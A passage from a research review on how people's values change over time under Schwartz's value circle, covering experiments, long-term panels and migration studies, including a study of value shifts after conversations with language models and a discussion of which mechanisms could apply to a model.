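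Other experiments in the review do not fit a simple trade-off. Hirose asked people to imagine the pleasure of achieving each of their values, and their importance ratings then rose. Three months later, only the ratings for protection of the environment, social justice and social order were still higher. The first two belong to universalism and the third to security, which lies well away from universalism on the circle. Ma and colleagues followed four people who lived in a sealed space-habitat simulation for 180 days. Power and universalism became less important to them, while benevolence, universalism's neighbour on the circle, became more important. With four participants and no control group, this is only weak evidence that demanding surroundings can move neighbouring values in opposite directions. It makes sense that people in a sealed cabin would care more about their companions' welfare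 and that everyone else's would seem more remote.

Bardi and Goodwin count any difference in a person's ratings or rankings of values as value change, whether it is a brief response to an experiment or a long-term shift. Readers therefore need to know how long an effect lasts, but only the studies by Arieli and colleagues and by Hirose included a later follow-up. Russo and colleagues also warn that researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished, so the success rate in their review, where nearly every manipulation worked, is probably too high.

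### When people talk with a language model

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which nobody tried to change a particular value. The researchers recruited 200 adults in the United States. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice and completed a questionnaire on their own values. All three dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a person was choosing between a better-paid job in another city and staying put with a partner.

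The groups differed only in the second round. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had instructed the models to act as thinking partners, without recommending a decision or arguing for any value. The control group read a fixed text about the same dilemma in the same chat window but could not reply. The researchers had compiled this text from the three models' output. The comparison therefore separates the effect of conversation with an AI system from the effect of reading AI-written text. Nobody used a model in the third round.

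The researchers used a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, split into three parallel sets of 19 portraits so that nobody saw the same portrait twice. They calculated a personal focus score from the centred ratings by subtracting the average for conservation and self-transcendence from the average for openness to change and self-enhancement. After the conversations, the increase in this score exceeded the control group's by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, on a six-point scale. These differences (*d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37) are similar to what psychologists achieve when they deliberately try to change a value.

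Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Self-transcendence fell in the centred scores, as the circle predicts, but hardly changed in the raw ratings, where it fell by 0.01 to 0.20 points. Participants' average rating across all the portraits had risen by 0.07 to 0.26 points, so centring made self-transcendence look lower. Rahman and colleagues conclude that people did not report a comparable loss of concern for others.

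Centring explains only part of the shift. Rahman and colleagues calculated how well the changes in the four higher-order groups fitted a turn of the whole circle, in which each group moves by the opposite amount to the group across from it. The fit was at least 99% in all three conversation conditions. It would have been only about 67% if self-enhancement had risen and no other raw rating had changed, so other values must have moved too. Because self-transcendence stayed almost level, a fit this close means that the average gain across openness and conservation must have been a little under half the gain in self-enhancement. The participants' priorities turned towards self-enhancement because most values became more important to them by different amounts, with little actual loss in self-transcendence.

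By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the three conversation groups no longer differed reliably from the control group. Their scores had dropped by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's had continued to rise slightly. How much participants liked or trusted the model they had talked to did not predict how much they changed.

It is unclear what in the conversations caused the shift. Talking with a model added nearly four minutes to the second round, so the extra time spent thinking about the dilemma may have mattered as much as anything the model wrote. Because every dilemma involved the same conflict, the results may not apply to conversations about other subjects. This procedure and the one used by Arieli and colleagues both took half an hour or less and had initial effects of about half a standard deviation. The effect Arieli and colleagues found was still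 detectable after four weeks, while the effect of talking to a model had gone by the next task. Arieli's students had spent their time recalling their own kindness and arguing for a specific value, while the people who talked to the models had been trying to solve someone else's problem.

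## Long-term studies of how people's values change

In the experiments, researchers chose which value to try to change and usually measured the others soon afterwards. In ordinary life, a person may start a degree, lose a parent and fall in love in the same year, and these events can raise opposing values at the same time. Bardi and colleagues therefore asked whether people's values still change along the lines of Schwartz's circle when nobody is directing them. In 2009 they published four studies, each with two surveys of the same people.

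### Mapping which values change together

The researchers mapped the changes in two ways. In one, they subtracted each person's first score for a value from the second and found the two dimensions that captured most of the variation in these differences. On the resulting plot, values that tended to rise and fall together are close together, and values that tended to move in opposite directions are on opposite sides.

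The other map used changes in each value's rank in a person's hierarchy. The researchers drew it once freely and once under the theory's constraint that straight lines separate the four higher-order groups. They then compared the two versions' stress, a measure of misfit on which 0 is perfect, 0.10 is good and 0.20 is fair. If the theory is right, the constraint should add little stress.

| Participants | Time between surveys | Questionnaire | Variation captured by two dimensions | Stress with constraint | Stress without |
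|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 school pupils, mostly in Germany | 9 months | Portraits | 36% | 0.074 | 0.068 |
| 129 new students at the University of Kent | 1 year | Schwartz Value Survey | 36% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 119 new students at the University of Kent | 3 months | Schwartz Value Survey | 33% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | Best-worst choices | 33% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

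The constraint made little difference except among the students surveyed three months apart, where it raised stress by about half, making the fit worse than fair. Part of the increase came from requiring hedonism to fall within openness to change, although Schwartz's theory puts it partly in self-enhancement. Stress fell to 0.20 when the researchers dropped that requirement. They had suspected that values might change chaotically at first and take time to settle into the usual pattern. The poorer fit after three months is consistent with this, but with so few students it could also be due to chance.

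The constraint only determines which region of the map a value belongs in, so the order of the values on the plots is a stricter test of the theory. Among the school pupils, the order matched Schwartz's except that two pairs of neighbours were swapped, achievement with power and universalism with benevolence. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 orders, and fewer than a hundred of those are this close to Schwartz's, so the match is very unlikely to be due to chance.

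The two dimensions captured 33% to 36% of the variation, only somewhat more than they would have if the values had changed independently of one another. Centring ten values leaves nine independent dimensions, so two dimensions would then capture 22% of the variation in a very large sample. In smaller samples, chance correlations raise this figure, to roughly 25% for 811 people and 30% for about 120. The circle describes how changes in values tend to line up, but most of the change in any one value was largely unrelated to it.

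### Where the changes departed from the circle

In each of the three smaller studies, one value was far from its expected position on the circle. Among the students surveyed a year apart, changes in achievement followed neither dimension. Among those resurveyed after three months, stimulation lay close to tradition and conformity, which should be roughly opposite it. In the third study, changes in stimulation and hedonism, which are neighbours on the circle, correlated at −0.26, well below the −0.11 that centring alone produces.

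Universalism and benevolence swapped places in all three studies of young people. This is a minor deviation, since the two are neighbours and often swap when researchers compare different people. They swapped here because people whose universalism rose tended to lose self-direction, its neighbour on the other side, and lost more of the other self-focused values than people whose benevolence rose. Bardi and colleagues suggest that when someone starts to care more about equality or the environment, the personal sacrifices are obvious at once, while the open-mindedness that universalism shares with self-direction takes longer to have an effect, but they did not test this. Under the formula for side effects, universalism and self-direction should rise together, so its prediction about compatible values can fail even for neighbours.

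In the Australian study, the researchers split universalism into a part about nature and a part about society. Changes in the social part, which includes social justice and a world at peace, were positively correlated with changes in security (0.17), while changes in the nature part were not (−0.09). The security items included national security and social order, so both sets of items concern the state of society. Values may therefore change together because they concern the same subject, even when the motives behind them differ.

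### Trade-offs built into the scores

Three of the four studies used centred ratings, which force some values to fall when another rises, so the scoring itself could have produced the trade-offs they found. Bardi and colleagues reply that centring doesn't explain why the falls come from the opposing side of the circle. This is a good defence of the order of the values around the circle, since centring alone would spread the losses evenly.

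It is a weaker defence of the claim that opposing values fall. The researchers report slight increases among compatible values and decreases among opposing ones, and centring would help create this imbalance by making gains look smaller and losses larger.

They also point out that centring doesn't affect the maps based on rank, since subtracting a constant from all of a person's ratings leaves their order unchanged. But ranks also force trade-offs, as do the best-worst choices in the Australian study, which did not use centring. So none of the main analyses could show all the values rising together.

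In a footnote, the researchers say they also ran both centred and uncentred change scores through a program that fits circular structures. The results were promising, but the program produced errors in the three smaller samples. The researchers do not report the correlations between raw changes in opposing values, which would show whether people who came to care more about power also came to care less about others in absolute terms.

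### Lasting change or passing error

With only two surveys, it is hard to tell a change in someone's values from a change in how they happened to answer. Some of the scores were not very consistent to begin with. A standard formula estimates how much of the variation in change scores is real:

reliability of the change = (*R* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Here *R* is the reliability of the questionnaire score, estimated from how strongly answers to the items for a value correlate with one another, and *r* is the correlation between the two surveys. Among the school pupils, achievement had an *R* of 0.79 and an *r* of 0.61. The formula gives 0.46, so a little under half of the variation in achievement change scores was real. For tradition, *R* was 0.47 and *r* was 0.66, which gives a negative number, so the formula detects no real change. The formula underestimates real change in broad values like tradition,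 whose items differ in content and so correlate less, but its results still suggest that error made up a large part of the changes the researchers mapped.

Purely random error would blur the circle, but correlated errors could reproduce it. Suppose a pupil fills in the second questionnaire just after a quarrel with friends, and for that afternoon rates helpfulness, forgiveness and fairness lower and getting ahead higher. The change scores would fit the circle well, although the pupil's values would be back to normal by the next day. Since people's answers have a circular pattern at any one moment, passing moods could produce the same pattern in the differences between two moments.

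Bardi and colleagues acknowledge that the changes may have been fleeting, but they would still count them as value change. They also controlled for the first set of scores to check that the maps did not merely repeat the structure of people's starting values. That check does not remove errors made in the second survey.

Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, used a method that deals with part of the problem. A group of 187 people completed a short version of the portraits questionnaire in July 2020, when infections were low, and about 100 days later, in November, at the height of the second wave. The analysis relied on a latent change model, which works in three steps:

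1. The model treats a higher-order group, such as conservation, as a hidden quantity behind several measured values (here security, conformity and tradition). What these have in common counts as conservation, and the rest counts as error.
2. It does this for both surveys, once the researcher has confirmed that the questions worked in the same way each time.
3. It defines conservation in November as conservation in July plus a change. The change thus becomes a hidden quantity too, with its own average, its own spread between people and its own correlations with other changes.

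Vecchione used raw ratings for this model, so a rise in one group of values did not have to be offset by a fall in another. None of the four groups changed on average, but people differed significantly in how much their ratings of each group changed. Changes in self-enhancement were not significantly correlated with changes in self-transcendence, nor were changes in conservation with changes in openness, so the changes did not clearly show the opposition expected between these groups. The same people's priorities at the time of each survey did show it, with centred scores for these pairs correlating at between −0.52 and −0.67.

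This is the most direct challenge to Bardi and colleagues' findings, but it is far from conclusive. A sample of 187 could easily miss a modest correlation, especially with a questionnaire that measured conservation poorly (reliability of about 0.5). Raw ratings can also hide a real trade-off if people rate everything a little higher or lower the second time. The model also removes only the error that is specific to each measured value. If a frightening news report raised someone's ratings of security, conformity and tradition for a day, the model would still count this as a change in conservation.

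Another of Vecchione's results is closer to an experiment because it involves a specific cause. Conservation values rose more among the 44 people whose finances had worsened since the start of the pandemic than among the rest. If compensatory change were strong, their openness values should have fallen relative to the rest. The estimated effect on openness was slightly positive, at 0.06, though the confidence interval of −0.17 to 0.35 includes a modest fall.

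At least some of the change was probably real. People whose conservation or openness values had risen also reported more matching behaviour, such as obeying traffic rules (conservation) or looking for exciting activities (openness), even after Vecchione controlled for their values in July. But the November survey measured both behaviour and values, so a passing mood could have affected both sets of answers.

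### How much adults change

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019) systematically reviewed 19 publications on 25 samples of adults surveyed at least twice. Most people kept roughly the same position relative to others in how strongly they held each value, even through potentially life-changing events. The changes that did occur were small and rarely in the direction that theories or comparisons between age groups had predicted.

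*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) covers 1,599 people in the Netherlands who answered all seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. People's scores for a given value had an average correlation of 0.53 between consecutive surveys, and a correlation of 0.44 over the full twelve years.

The correlation was 0.53 after one year, no lower after three years, and still 0.44 after twelve. If people's values had been shifting steadily, the longer gaps should have lowered it much more. Error and passing moods would lower all the correlations by about the same amount, whatever the gap. If the one-year figure mostly reflects how repeatable the answers are, the stability of the underlying values over twelve years was about 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83. This estimate is somewhat too high if people's values did change during that one year. Even so, it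 implies that studies with gaps of a year or less, like three of the four by Bardi and colleagues, pick up a lot of fluctuation and little lasting change.

Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, so most people's rankings were recognisably the same after twelve years. Rankings were least stable among the youngest generation, born between 1980 and 1992, whose average correlation was 0.48.

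Other researchers have described adult values as much more changeable. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same Dutch panel, over eleven years. Depending on the value, 41% to 55% of the variation in scores came from changes in individuals' scores over time, and the rest from differences between people. But the share from changes over time includes error and temporary ups and downs. Differences between people in their steady upward or downward trends accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation.

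### Average trends in the long panels

These panels could show whether a person's opposing values move apart over decades. So far, their published results mostly describe averages.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues analysed two German panels in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists for 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. The other surveyed a sample of 7,833 people from the general population over 26 years, from an average age of 21 to about 45. The table shows the estimated changes in raw ratings over the whole period. The activists used a nine-point scale and the general population a four-point scale, so the sizes of the changes are comparable only within a row.

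| Group | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace activists | +0.22 | −0.20 | 0.00 | +0.49 |
| General population without higher education | +0.15 | −0.35 | −0.43 | +0.36 |
| General population with higher education | +0.15 | −0.23 | −0.43 | +0.40 |

In the general population, both pairs of opposing values moved apart. These are raw ratings, so centring didn't cause the falls. Among the activists, self-transcendence and self-enhancement also moved apart, but conservation rose by half a point while openness dipped in their thirties and then recovered completely. The large gain in conservation therefore came with no lasting loss of its opposite, openness.

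The clearer result in the general population may also have a simpler explanation. The survey was not designed around Schwartz's theory. Its conservation items were about having a happy partnership and having children, and its openness items were about travelling and fulfilling one's potential. Many people start a family between 21 and 45 and have less time to travel, so their ratings may have followed their stage of life without either value affecting the other.

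In the Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues found a mixed pattern. Among the youngest generation, universalism and benevolence rose while power fell, as the circle predicts. But self-direction and security, which are in opposing groups, both rose, and stimulation fell although it is next to self-direction. This generation included only 106 people. Some opposing values also rose together during the pandemic. Vecchione describes a Polish survey in which obeying rules and thinking independently were both more important about four weeks into the first lockdown than nine months before it. In an Australian survey that used best-worst choices, conservation rose and openness fell at the start of the pandemic, as expected. By the end of 2020, openness had returned to its earlier level and conservation had begun to decline, which fits the prediction that changes fade when their cause weakens.

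The larger Dutch analysis shows how much the scoring method can matter over a long period. Among men of average age, the centred scores for universalism and conformity rose over the years. In the raw ratings, which Smallenbroek and Stanciu also published, universalism stayed level and the other six values fell. Universalism rose in the centred scores because the men's ratings of the other values had fallen. A reader who saw only the centred scores might have concluded that these men had come to care more about equality and peace.

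Averages also hide how differently individuals change. Centred scores for universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, but the spread of individual trends around this average was twice as large. If the trends follow a bell curve, universalism fell for nearly a third of people while the average rose. Leijen and colleagues and Smallenbroek and Stanciu both modelled one value at a time, so their results don't show whether the people whose universalism rose were also those whose interest in achievement declined. To test this, researchers would have to model both values together and correlate people's trends in one with their trends in the other. The Dutch panel would suit this test well because it surveyed the same people repeatedly, which would help separate lasting trends from errors that affected only one survey.

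Research on children has the same limitation. *The development of social values in childhood and early adolescence* (Murcia-Álvarez, Tendais and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 papers on children aged 5 to 14, concludes that patterns of change support the compatibilities and oppositions in the circle. However, the review was designed to cover shifts in averages and in children's positions relative to one another, not trade-offs within a child.

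### Who changes most

If people adapt their values to their circumstances, those whose lives change most should also show the largest changes in values. Bardi and colleagues tested this in the Australian study. At the second survey, participants reported which of 33 events had happened to them in the previous two years. Each event had a score for how disruptive it usually is, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher total scores had changed more across all their values, with a correlation of 0.25. Older people had changed slightly less, but the correlation with age was weaker (−0.15).

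A correlation of 0.25 means that life events accounted for about 6% of the differences between people in how much their values changed. The life-event total also barely predicted which values would change. When the researchers looked at the eleven values separately, the total predicted the size of the change only for tradition, and it didn't predict whether tradition rose or fell. With eleven tests, that one result could easily be chance. Such weak prediction makes sense because the total combines very different events, and a divorce and a promotion probably push values in different directions. Vecchione's finding on finances suggests that a specific event can have a more predictable effect.

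A person's existing values may also affect how much those values change. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 samples, totalling 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultures. The study measured how poorly each child's first set of answers fitted the usual structure of values. A child who rated power and benevolence equally high, or rated achievement high but its neighbour in the structure, power, low, would fit poorly. The study then measured how much the child's values changed over the following months or years, using both the largest change in any single value and the spread of changes across all ten.

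Children whose values were initially structured less like Schwartz's theoretical circle, or less like their peers' values, changed more later on. Of 88 correlations calculated using different measures and samples, 80 were positive and statistically significant. Averaged across samples, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.20 for the comparison with Schwartz's circle and between 0.29 and 0.40 for the comparison with peers. The link was about equally strong in younger and older children.

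Daniel and colleagues suggest that clashing priorities are uncomfortable or make it hard to act, which pushes people to change them. If so, the circle would help to drive change as well as describe values. But careless answers could produce the same correlation. A child who ticks boxes almost at random will fit any sensible structure poorly and will answer quite differently the next time, even if the child's values have not changed. The study measured how much values changed, but not whether the changes made them more coherent. If clashing priorities drive change, the children who started with the poorest fit should move towards the circle and stay there, and their later answers should become as consistent as those of other children.

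## Migration and other chosen changes of surroundings

In most long-term studies, people's lives were changing in many different ways, so researchers couldn't predict which values would rise. Migration is more informative because everyone in the study goes through the same kind of event, which changes their work, friends, language and public services at once. Many migrants also apply long before they leave, so researchers can measure their values before the move.

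### Ingrian Finns before and after the move

Ingrian Finns are descendants of Finns who settled in the seventeenth century in what is now Russia. Between 1990 and 2011, Finnish law gave them the right to move to Finland. In spring 2008, researchers surveyed prospective migrants at language courses that the Finnish authorities ran in Russia, and surveyed them again after the move.

Lönnqvist and colleagues published the first results on values in 2011, as part of the University of Helsinki's *INPRES project*. In this study, 145 migrants completed the same questionnaire before and after moving, about 19 months apart. Universalism and security had become more important to them, and power and achievement less important.

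The changes did not last. In *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (2013), the same team followed up with 136 of the migrants two years after the move. Universalism and security were now declining and achievement was recovering. The researchers concluded that values change in response to new circumstances and then return close to where they started.

This result counts against the idea that changes after migration last because the new surroundings remain. The migrants were still in Finland, yet their values were moving back. They may have been responding to the upheaval of moving more than to Finland itself. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), note that security is not especially important to people in Finland, so the migrants probably did not learn to value it from their neighbours. The Finnish team thought security mattered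 more to the migrants because they felt less secure as newcomers, a feeling that would ease as they settled in. A similar reversal happened much faster in Poland during the first COVID-19 lockdown. According to *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, security and some other values rose in the first two weeks, but these increases had shrunk by the fourth week.

The Finnish results have several weaknesses:

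- *Dropout.* Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues (2015), in *The Mixed Blessings of Migration*, report that 225 people took part before the move, 155 at the first follow-up and 133 at the second. Those who left the study may have changed differently.
- *No comparison group.* The researchers compared migrants with their earlier selves, not with similar people who stayed in Russia. The financial crisis of 2008 came between the first two surveys and could have made security more important to people in either country.
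- *A late starting point.* Yijälä, Lönnqvist and colleagues (2012), in *Values as predictors of anticipated socio-cultural adaptation among potential migrants*, found that the prospective migrants had applied about twelve years earlier on average. Some 91% had already visited Finland, and 63% had friends or relatives there. Their values may have begun to change well before the first survey.

The average changes also poorly predict how any one migrant changed. Any two migrants' patterns of change shared only 2% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.14. If each person's changes combine a pattern common to all migrants with a personal one, this correlation means that the common pattern accounts for about 14% of the variation in a typical migrant's changes, and the rest is personal or measurement error.

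### How the changes fit the circle

The rise in universalism and the fall in power and achievement fit Schwartz's circle, where self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement. The rise in security is harder to explain. Security is next to power, so the two should move together, but power fell. If the ten values are evenly spaced, security and achievement are both 144 degrees from universalism, so the formula for side effects predicts that both would fall by the same amount when universalism rises.

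A single tilt of the whole circle, centred on tradition, could produce all four changes, since tradition lies midway between universalism and security. But then tradition, benevolence and conformity should have risen most, and none of them is among the increases the researchers highlight. Two separate pressures seem more likely, one making other people's welfare more important and the other making safety more important.

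Even so, the researchers found that the changes within individuals had a structure similar to the usual one. This is compatible with the average shift because a pressure that affects everyone can push the average in a direction the circle would not predict, while individual differences from that average still follow the circle. For example, a migrant whose universalism rose more than average could also have lost more interest in power than the average migrant.

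### Choosing a setting that already fits

People usually choose a new job, course or country, and may choose one that suits the values they already have. Bardi and colleagues followed police trainees, university students and migrants to test whether people's values fit a new setting from the start (selection) or come to fit it over time (socialisation).

The police study began with 81 trainees in England in their second week, before they had worked alongside experienced officers. The researchers compared their values with those of 912 people in the same age range from a national survey. The trainees already gave more weight to conformity and power, and less to self-direction, as the job seems to require. The two groups had answered different questionnaires, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

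Nine months later, after the trainees had made arrests and faced confrontations, none of their ten values had changed significantly on average. Power was exactly as important to them as before. Conformity had fallen slightly and self-direction had risen slightly, the opposite of what socialisation would produce. However, only 39 trainees completed both surveys, enough to detect a change of about half a standard deviation but not a small one.

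The student study compared 131 psychology students with 65 business students at the start of each of their three years at an English university. In their first month, the psychology students already rated benevolence and universalism about half a point higher than the business students did, and power 1.19 points lower, on a nine-point scale. Over the next two years, none of these three values changed significantly in either group.

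A month of lectures could conceivably have created the gap, so the researchers also surveyed 107 prospective students, 8 to 11 months before they were due to start. The future psychology students already rated power 1.29 points lower than the future business students, which is strong evidence that the difference came before the degree. A researcher who surveyed only final-year students could easily have concluded that business courses make people care about power.

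Students with particular career plans showed some hints of change. Power had become more important to psychology students considering a career in management, and benevolence less important to those considering a highly paid career. But the researchers asked about careers only in the final year, so the change in values may have come before the career plans.

### Polish migrants in Britain

For the third study, the researchers recruited 418 Polish people within three months of their arrival in Britain and surveyed them twice more at nine-month intervals. They analysed the 151 who stayed in Britain and completed all three surveys. They also used a European survey to compare the values of young adults in Britain and Poland. The table shows the eight values on which the two countries differed significantly. All scores are centred. The first two columns of figures come from a shorter version of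 the questionnaire than the last.

| Value | Britain minus Poland | New migrants minus Poland | Migrants' change over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Stimulation | +0.21 | +0.47 | −0.03 |
| Hedonism | +0.62 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Benevolence | +0.28 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Tradition | −0.27 | −0.44 | +0.07 |
| Conformity | −0.68 | −0.49 | +0.01 |
| Security | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.06 |
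| Power | −0.26 | −0.73 | +0.34 |

The new migrants differed significantly from people in Poland on every value except hedonism and benevolence, and every difference was toward British values. For stimulation, tradition, security and power, the difference was larger than the gap between Poland and Britain. So most of the fit between the migrants' values and British ones was in place within three months of arrival, and only self-direction and power changed significantly after that.

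Bardi and colleagues attribute these later changes partly to socialisation, since the migrants' overall profile became more similar to the British one. The changes in individual values support this explanation less convincingly. The migrants' self-direction started close to the British average and ended above it. The researchers suggest that the migrants may have overcompensated in trying to fit in, or may have had more freedom to pursue their own goals. Power started below both the British and Polish averages and rose closer to both.

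The Ingrian Finns' results suggest another explanation for the change in power. Moving may have made power less important to the Polish migrants for a while, and the later rise may have been a rebound. Without a survey from before they left Poland, there is no way to tell.

The two changes also don't fit the circle. Self-direction and power are 144 degrees apart, so one should fall when the other rises. Universalism and stimulation are next to self-direction and should have risen with it, but they barely changed. The scoring may explain part of this. Changes in centred scores should cancel out across the questionnaire, yet eight of the ten values rose between the first and last surveys, and the other two fell by only 0.03 and 0.06. If the scores in the last survey are all slightly too high, the real gain in self-direction was smaller.

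The researchers conclude that values change more when more parts of a person's life change. A police trainee who values independence can still pursue it at weekends, whereas a migrant's whole life changes. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three groups that also differed in size, in the time between surveys and in the values that mattered in their new setting.

### Comparing migrants with two countries

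*Value Adaptation to a New Social Environment* (Rudnev, 2013), a much larger study, examined whether migrants' values are closer to those of the country where they were born or the country where they live. It used five rounds of the same European survey from between 2002 and 2010. The sample included 11,220 people who had been born in one of 34 countries and lived in another.

Rudnev used a statistical model that separates the influence of the birth country from that of the host country. This is possible because migrants from each birth country live in many host countries, and each host country has migrants from many places. The first two columns of figures show how much of the variation in migrants' values each country accounted for. The last two show how much higher a migrant's score was, on average, when the score of that country's natives was one point higher.

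| Values | Variation due to birth country | Variation due to host country | Link with birth country's values | Link with host country's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 2% | 12% | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Conservation | 2% | 14% | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Self-transcendence | 2% | 6% | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Self-enhancement | 2% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.73 |

For all four groups of values, the host country mattered more than the birth country. Rudnev had expected the opposite, because many researchers believe that people form their values early in life and then keep them. But the two countries together accounted for at most 16% of the variation, so migrants with the same birth and host countries still differed greatly from one another.

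Rudnev interprets these results as evidence that values keep changing throughout life. But the study is cross-sectional, meaning that it surveyed each person only once, and several other processes would produce the same pattern:

- *Choice of country.* People may move to countries that suit them. If Rudnev's method were applied to the Polish migrants in their first weeks in Britain, they would already look well adapted.
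- *Return.* Migrants who don't fit in may go home, which leaves behind those who do. Of the 214 Polish migrants who answered the last survey, 40 had already returned to Poland.
- *Upbringing.* The sample included people who had arrived as children. They may have formed their values in the host country in the first place, without ever holding different ones.
- *Language.* Most migrants answered in the same language as the host country's natives, while people in their birth country answered in another. As Rudnev points out, a difference in translation could make migrants look more like their neighbours than they are.

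The time migrants had spent in the host country had no significant effect on any of the four groups of values, but this doesn't rule out adaptation. The analysis tested whether longer stays raised or lowered a value for migrants in general. If migrants from conservative countries become less conservative and others become more conservative, these changes can cancel out. A better test would be whether the link between migrants' values and the host country's values grows stronger the longer they stay.

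More recent surveys still don't show what immigrants valued before they moved. *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation* (2025) compared natives with immigrants already living in Europe. After allowing for age, sex and education, it found that the immigrants gave more weight to conservation and self-enhancement, and slightly more to self-transcendence. Ohana, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Aggression and personal values in immigrant adolescents*, surveyed 180 young people four times over two years, but all of them were already living in Israel.

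The same selection problem can arise when someone compares language models from different companies and attributes their differences to a single training method. The models may already have differed before that training.

### A lottery for jobs abroad

The best way to rule out selection is to assign the opportunity to migrate at random. In *Bridging the Gulf* (2024), the political scientists Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth report the first randomised trial that led to people moving overseas. The participants were nearly 400 people in Mizoram, in north-east India, who were looking for jobs abroad. A lottery offered half of them a place on a programme that trained and recruited people for hotel and restaurant work in the Persian Gulf. The researchers surveyed everyone before the five-week training course began, according to a timeline in *Bringing Autocracy Home*.

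Two years after the programme started, people who received the offer were more accepting of other ethnic groups, cultures and nationalities than people in the control group, and more supportive of international cooperation. Because the lottery decided who received the offer, people's original values cannot explain the difference.

In *How Migrating Overseas Shapes Political Preferences*, Gaikwad and colleagues report a less expected result from the same trial, that migration made people's views on taxation and welfare more conservative. The trial measured attitudes, not Schwartz's values, so it's only indirect evidence about the circle. But tolerance and social justice both belong to universalism, and a general rise in universalism should have made people more favourable to redistribution as well as to foreigners. The researchers attribute the change in economic views partly to the migrants'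 higher earnings, and the change in tolerance to contact with people from other cultures. If they are right, two features of migration changed people's attitudes in ways that a single change in universalism would not explain.

### Many pressures at once

The lottery shows that the opportunity to migrate caused the changes, but not which part of the experience was responsible. The programme gave people training, a job, more money, a new country and new colleagues. Lönnqvist and colleagues found that the Ingrian Finns' lives also changed in several ways. Their satisfaction with life rose after the move, their self-esteem fell, and support from friends and family dropped and then recovered. Money problems and the stress of adapting to a new culture made some people's experience much harder than others'.

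Each of these pressures could affect a value directly. A migrant whose qualifications count for little in Finland might give up on professional success, and achievement would become less important to them even if universalism stayed the same. Losing touch with friends could make security more important, and finding new ones could reverse the change. The average shifts after migration therefore cannot show what happens to the other values when only one changes. To separate the effects of these pressures, researchers would have to survey migrants before they left and compare those who later faced different pressures, such as those who found work in their profession and those who did not.

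## Why human values move together, and which reasons could apply to a model

Migration can change several values at once for separate reasons, but this doesn't explain why changing one value would change others. Psychologists have proposed several causes for that: limited time and money, repeated inner conflict, dissatisfaction with oneself, the approval of other people, and links between words. More than one of these may affect people. A language model meets the conditions for only some of them.

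### Limited time and resources

Someone who spends the evening at the office can't spend it visiting a sick friend. Schwartz's theory relies on such trade-offs, and Bardi and colleagues use them to explain why universalism competes with the self-focused values.

However, scarcity alone would not arrange values in a circle. Universalism and benevolence are neighbours on the circle, yet volunteering with refugees (universalism) competes for the same weekends as looking after an elderly parent (benevolence). Scarcity also can't directly explain the Cardiff experiment, where students moved the opposing values down a list without giving up any time or money. Scarcity is more likely to matter over years, as people find out what they have to give up for their priorities.

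A model doesn't have to divide limited time among its values as a person does. Developers can run many copies of it at once, and helping one user takes nothing away from the next. But space within a single answer is limited. Hunter and colleagues, for example, capped answers at 512 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 400 words, so an answer that used half of them for sympathy had less room for career advice. Some requests also allow only one decision, such as whether to write a misleading advertisement or refuse. These limits force a trade-off in that answer, but they don't change the model's weights, so they are no reason to expect the opposing value to weaken in other conversations.

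### Conflicts that keep coming back

Bardi and colleagues' explanation is that people change their values to escape recurring conflicts. For example, an employee who has come to value both conformity and self-direction more feels torn each time she is given an objectionable order. Neighbouring values that move apart cause the same problem. If conformity rises while security falls, the first change favours obeying and the second favours refusing. The employee will also have mixed feelings about a colleague who obeys, and other people may think badly of her if she behaves inconsistently. One such episode probably changes nothing, but after many of them, the person raises or lowers one of the values to end the discomfort.

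This explanation covers why opposing values move apart and why compatible values stay together. The evidence for it is indirect and weak. It comes from the children whose poorly fitting values changed more later, and from the University of Kent students, whose changes fitted the circle better over a year than over three months. Bardi and colleagues also predict that concern for social justice and concern for security, which rose and fell together over two years in Australia, will move in opposite directions over a longer period.

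The Cardiff experiment counts against recurring conflict as the only cause. Maio and colleagues found that opposing values declined within a single session, before the students' new priorities could have caused any trouble in their lives. Recurring conflict could still have played a part if the students had already learned from experience which values clash and applied that knowledge immediately.

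This process requires a person to carry something over from one conflict to the next. A model in ordinary use does not do this, because its weights stay the same between conversations. During a long task, a model might meet a conflict repeatedly and settle on one way of handling it, but it would lose that approach when the task ended unless the developer saved it in notes or trained on the transcript.

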